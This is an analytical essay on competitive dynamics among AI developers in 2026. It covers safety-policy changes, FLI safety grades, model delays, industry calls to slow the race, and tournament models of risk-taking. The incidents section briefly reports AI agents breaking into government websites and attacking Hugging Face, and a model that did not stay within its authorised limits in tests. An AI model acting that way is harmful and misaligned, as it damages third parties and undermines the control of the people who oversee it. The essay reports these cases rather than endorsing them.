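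Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

This resembles the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes full precautions only when its lead is large enough. OpenAI's clause is more like the matching of risks in the experiment. But these are analogies, and a company can also defend both clauses with Gan's argument that one laboratory's restraint does little good alone, which would apply whatever the company's position in the race. The clauses also only reserve the right to relax a company's rules, and the company may never use it.

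Both companies are among the leaders, so the clauses are weak evidence of whether trailing companies gamble. Evaluators for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that rates AI companies' safety, judged that four leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were "moving the goalposts" on their commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Min (2026), in the Seoul Shinmun article *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, reports that the four had weakened or abandoned thresholds at which they had promised to stop development. FLI feared that this would press other companies to lower their standards too.

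### Do trailing developers score lower?

FLI's grades of July 2026 seem at first to support the idea that competitors who are behind take more risk. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. These three companies build many of the most capable models. Meta came fourth with a D+, while xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each received an F, according to Min.

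There are several other explanations. Larger and richer companies can afford more safety staff. The evaluators relied on public information and on what companies told them. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the evaluators' survey. Mistral said the criteria did not suit its approach of publishing models that anyone can download and modify. A company with a weaker model may also have less to guard against, so spending less on safeguards need not mean taking more risk.

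Comparing the same company at different times would be a better test, just as Genakos and Pagliero compared the same weightlifter at different ranks. Meta rose two places in the 2026 index and xAI fell three, but researchers would also need to know whether each company's position in the capability race had changed beforehand. With nine companies and two reports a year, collecting enough evidence would take a long time. The existing grades show a difference between leaders and trailers, whereas the loosening of commitments is a change over time, which FLI observed mostly among the leaders.

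### Incidents and pauses in 2026

High grades did not prevent accidents. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language account of the debate, cites a Euronews report that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into American and Australian government websites and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Companies with the most capable agents have more opportunities for this kind of accident, so a count of incidents would not show who was most careless.

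The leaders also slowed down at times. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision in September to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first main stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied that any incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, but continued smaller-scale research.

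These decisions might mean that being ahead lets a developer be careful. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms slow down when the risk becomes high enough, whoever is ahead. Fear of regulators, lawsuits or lost customers would slow them down too. Anthropic's delay came days after it first sold shares to the public, and new shareholders would probably dislike both delays and disasters.

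Meta, which was behind the leaders, also held back a model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, since companies could make such decisions themselves.

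### Who wants a slower race

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. They wrote that each company faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Amodei made a similar case in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) described the four biggest laboratories as setting aside years of feuds to endorse a slower pace.

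In his second essay, published with the news of Anthropic's delay, Amodei calls for legislation because voluntary measures would not bind everyone. Among other rules, he proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. OpenAI has proposed that companies limit how far their models can exceed human abilities until they have better safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But laboratories calculate perplexity differently, and OpenAI hasn't said what should happen to a laboratory that breaks the limit.

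Competitors could have selfish reasons to support such limits. If everyone slows by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead, so a common speed limit protects a leader's position, as locking in does in a tournament. On this view, leaders should favour a slowdown and trailers should oppose it. Zuckerberg's position fits, but Musk's does not, since xAI is usually ranked behind the leading three. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also disagrees with Amodei and Altman, but he sells chips to all the competitors and would lose orders if they trained fewer models.

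Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competition. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and many voters are wary of the industry. Competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down could break cartel law, which is one reason to leave the decision to governments. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from going faster as before.

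### Does a lead let the careful set the pace?

Some people argue that careful developers should race, because a careful leader can use its lead to improve safety and a careless one would not. The formula for the leader's safety partly supports this, but a lead has to be large to reduce the risk much. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 still leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The careful team must also get ahead first, perhaps by skipping precautions it means to restore later.

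Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too and that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think. They reject the claim, often made by supporters of racing, that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

A leader may also be able to slow down without losing much of its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from the American laboratories. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and adopt methods that have already worked. If American companies held back new models for longer, their followers would have less to copy, and the gap might stay about the same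 or widen. Followers who can catch up by copying have little need to take big risks.

### Where the tournament model fits badly

Contestants in a rank-order tournament know when it ends, but AI companies compete without a fixed end date. A company with a weak model this spring can release a better one in the autumn, so it has less reason to take a large risk on any one release. The race in Stafford and colleagues' model does end, but they expect that in a race without a fixed finish, corner-cutting would peak when a competitor that is behind is about to drop out. If companies believe that the first to automate AI research will keep its lead permanently, they may act as if they face a deadline, even though nobody knows when it will come.

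AI development also differs from a winner-take-all contest because companies compete in several markets. They serve programmers, office workers, governments and people who want a free chatbot, and a company that trails in one market may lead in another. When second place is valuable, a company that is behind has something to lose by taking risks.

Shared losses can discourage or encourage a gamble. A company that caused a worldwide catastrophe would lose everything along with everyone else, unlike a competitor who is behind in a contest with fixed prizes. This is why moderate rivals in these models sometimes wait. Most AI accidents would be smaller, and outsiders would bear much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose faces appear in fake intimate images made without their consent. A company that bears little of the harm has less to lose from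 a failed gamble than one facing catastrophe.

Researchers also lack a measure of how much risk AI companies take. Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, but companies rarely disclose how much testing they skipped. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees. If these evaluators recorded how long each company tested its models, researchers could check whether testing gets shorter after a rival pulls ahead.
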